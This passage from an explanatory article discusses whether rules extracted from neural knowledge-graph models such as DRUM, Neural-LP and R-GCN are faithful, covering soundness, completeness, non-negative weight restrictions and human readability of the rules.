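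The model predicts who has which illness. Its score for "Alice has flu" is the number of Alice's contacts who have flu, and it predicts flu if the score is above 1.5. In other words, it takes two infected contacts. The obvious rule to extract is

diagnose(X, Y) ← contact(X, Z), diagnose(Z, Y)

DRUM multiplies this rule's two weights to get its confidence, 1 × 1 = 1, and prints every rule with a confidence above a chosen cut-off.

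1. With a cut-off of 0.5, DRUM prints the rule. Suppose Alice's only infected contact is Bob. The rule concludes that Alice has flu, but the model's score is 1, so it predicts no such thing. The rule is unsound.
2. With a cut-off of 1.5, DRUM prints nothing. An empty set of rules never contradicts the model, so it is sound. But if Bob and Carol both have flu, the model predicts flu for Alice and no rule explains why. The set is incomplete.

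No other cut-off helps, and neither does any other ordinary rule. An ordinary rule applies as soon as its conditions fit the facts once. If it mentions two contacts, Z and W, both can stand for Bob. To match the model, the rule has to require two different people:

diagnose(X, Y) ← contact(X, Z), diagnose(Z, Y), contact(X, W), diagnose(W, Y), Z ≠ W

Wang and colleagues present an algorithm that extracts a faithful set of such extended rules from any DRUM model. Despite the critics' complaint, the weights of such a network can therefore be turned into an exact logical description. However, the extraction can take a lot of computation. With only two relations and chains of at most two steps, there are 20 possible chains, 16 of them with two steps. If the algorithm has to consider up to two matches for each of those 16, it goes through 2⁴ × 3¹⁶ combinations, about 689 million, for every relation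 it explains.

They offer two ways around this. One is to extract rules that are sound in general but are only guaranteed to explain the model's predictions on one particular set of facts. The other is to restrict the model so that rules are easier to extract. The restricted models remained competitive at filling in missing facts.

Tena Cucala and colleagues had already tried restricting Neural-LP so that it ignores how many times a rule matches. In the flu example, ten infected contacts would then count no more than one. With this restriction, the original extraction procedure always produces faithful rules, and accuracy on several standard benchmarks was similar to that of the unrestricted model. The rules extracted from the unrestricted model derived only a fraction of the facts it predicted, so they could not explain the rest.

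### Accurate networks without a single sound rule

A network can be accurate without following any rule in this strict sense. In *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules*, Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024) studied the R-GCN, a popular graph network for predicting missing facts. The network adds up the vectors of an object's neighbours, with separate weights for each kind of relation.

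Morris and colleagues tested whether an R-GCN learns rules by building rules into its data. They took existing datasets of facts and added the consequences of simple patterns, such as "if R(X, Y) then S(X, Y)" or "if R(X, Y) then R(Y, X)". In one dataset, most of the positive examples were consequences of the first pattern, which should have made it as easy as possible to learn. The network reached 99.66% accuracy, but they proved that no rule in the logical language they studied is sound for it, including the rules that had produced the data. The same was true of every R-GCN they trained in the standard way.

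The reason is that the weights can be negative, so additional facts can lower a score. Suppose a network gives S(a, b) a score of 3 whenever R(a, b) holds, subtracts 0.1 for each unrelated fact of a certain kind about a, and predicts S(a, b) if the score is at least 1. With up to 20 of these unrelated facts, its predictions match the rule that R(a, b) implies S(a, b). With 21, the score falls to 0.9 and the network no longer predicts S(a, b). Morris and colleagues searched their trained networks for combinations of facts with a negative effect and found one for every output. Enough copies of such a combination will always cancel the prediction.

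Soundness is a demanding standard because a single set of facts, however bizarre, is enough to break it. The proof doesn't establish how many extra facts are needed, and with an accuracy of 99.66% such cases must be rare in the test data. The network may still have learned something like the rule. But "this network has learned that R implies S" is false as a description of what it computes, and exceptions may well appear on graphs larger or denser than the ones in training.

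Setting all negative weights to zero after each training step ensures that extra facts never lower a score. This makes it possible to prove that a network follows a rule, such as the rule that X is a grandparent if X is the parent of some Z who is the parent of some Y.

1. Invent three people and give the network only the two facts that the rule needs.
2. Run the network. If it doesn't predict that X is a grandparent, the rule is unsound and these facts are the counterexample.
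3. Repeat this for the cases in which two or all three of the variables stand for the same person. There are five cases in total.

If the network makes the prediction in all five runs, it will make it in every family that contains such facts, however large, because nothing else in the family can lower the score. Probes and heatmaps don't give a comparable guarantee.

This restriction did little or no harm when the data followed only rules without exceptions. On six such collections, the restricted network's test accuracy was at most 0.12 percentage points below the ordinary network's, and on one collection it was higher, at 97.5% against 92.2%. Between 52% and 100% of the built-in rules were sound for the restricted network.

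Real knowledge often has exceptions, which require facts that can cancel a conclusion. Morris and colleagues therefore also built in rules of the form "if R(X, Y), and not S(Y, Z), then T(X, Y)". They also trained intermediate versions, in which they set small weights to zero until adding facts could no longer lower a given share of the outputs. The table gives the results for one mixed collection, in per cent.

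| Network | Accuracy | Sound rules, out of the built-in rules without exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary R-GCN | 89.0 | 0 |
| More than 0% of outputs cannot fall | 79.5 | 0 |
| More than 25% | 71.1 | 8 |
| More than 50% | 69.6 | 30 |
| No negative weights | 66.9 | 52 |

Here, accuracy falls with every gain in rules. How much accuracy a network loses by having provable rules seems to depend mostly on whether the relations have no exceptions, like "grandparent", or many, like "birds can fly". The method also covers only rules without "not", so an ordinary R-GCN might follow some rule with an exception that the method cannot express. Morris and colleagues plan to extend the method to such rules and to look at less strict definitions of soundness.

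### Whether people can read the rules

Faithful rules are of little use if nobody can follow them or if there are too many. On one standard benchmark, the networks without negative weights had an average of 13,640 sound rules with one condition. On another collection, Morris and colleagues counted 31 sound rules with one condition and 3,095 with two. Most of the longer rules are probably redundant, since adding a condition to a sound rule gives another sound rule. A program could delete the redundant rules, but someone has to decide which others to leave out.

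Symbolic learners have the same difficulty when programs get long and contain many invented relations. Evans and Grefenstette's own example of even numbers shows why. The system knows which number is zero and which number follows which, written succ(X, Y). It has to invent a further relation, here called q:

- even(X) ← zero(X)
- even(X) ← even(Y), q(Y, X)
- q(X, Y) ← succ(X, Z), succ(Z, Y)

The reader has to work out from the last line that q means "two more than". This takes a moment for one invented relation, but much longer when several refer to one another, as can happen in the program ∂ILP learned for Fizz-Buzz, a counting game with special words for multiples of three and five. When Evans and Grefenstette print such programs with helpful names, people have already done part of the work of interpreting the relations.

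They compare such programs with a large array of numbers, which is a weak test. A reader could follow each line and still be unable to use the program. A better test is whether people who have read the program answer new cases more accurately than people who have seen only the examples.

Familiar names can also mislead. Hillerström and Burghouts's system found the rule "a person is *on* a car". The rule is easy to read and the system follows it exactly, but the word "on" is wrong, which readers can discover only by looking at how the researchers computed the relation. They can't check "person" and "car" this way, because a neural network decides which parts of the photograph those words apply to.
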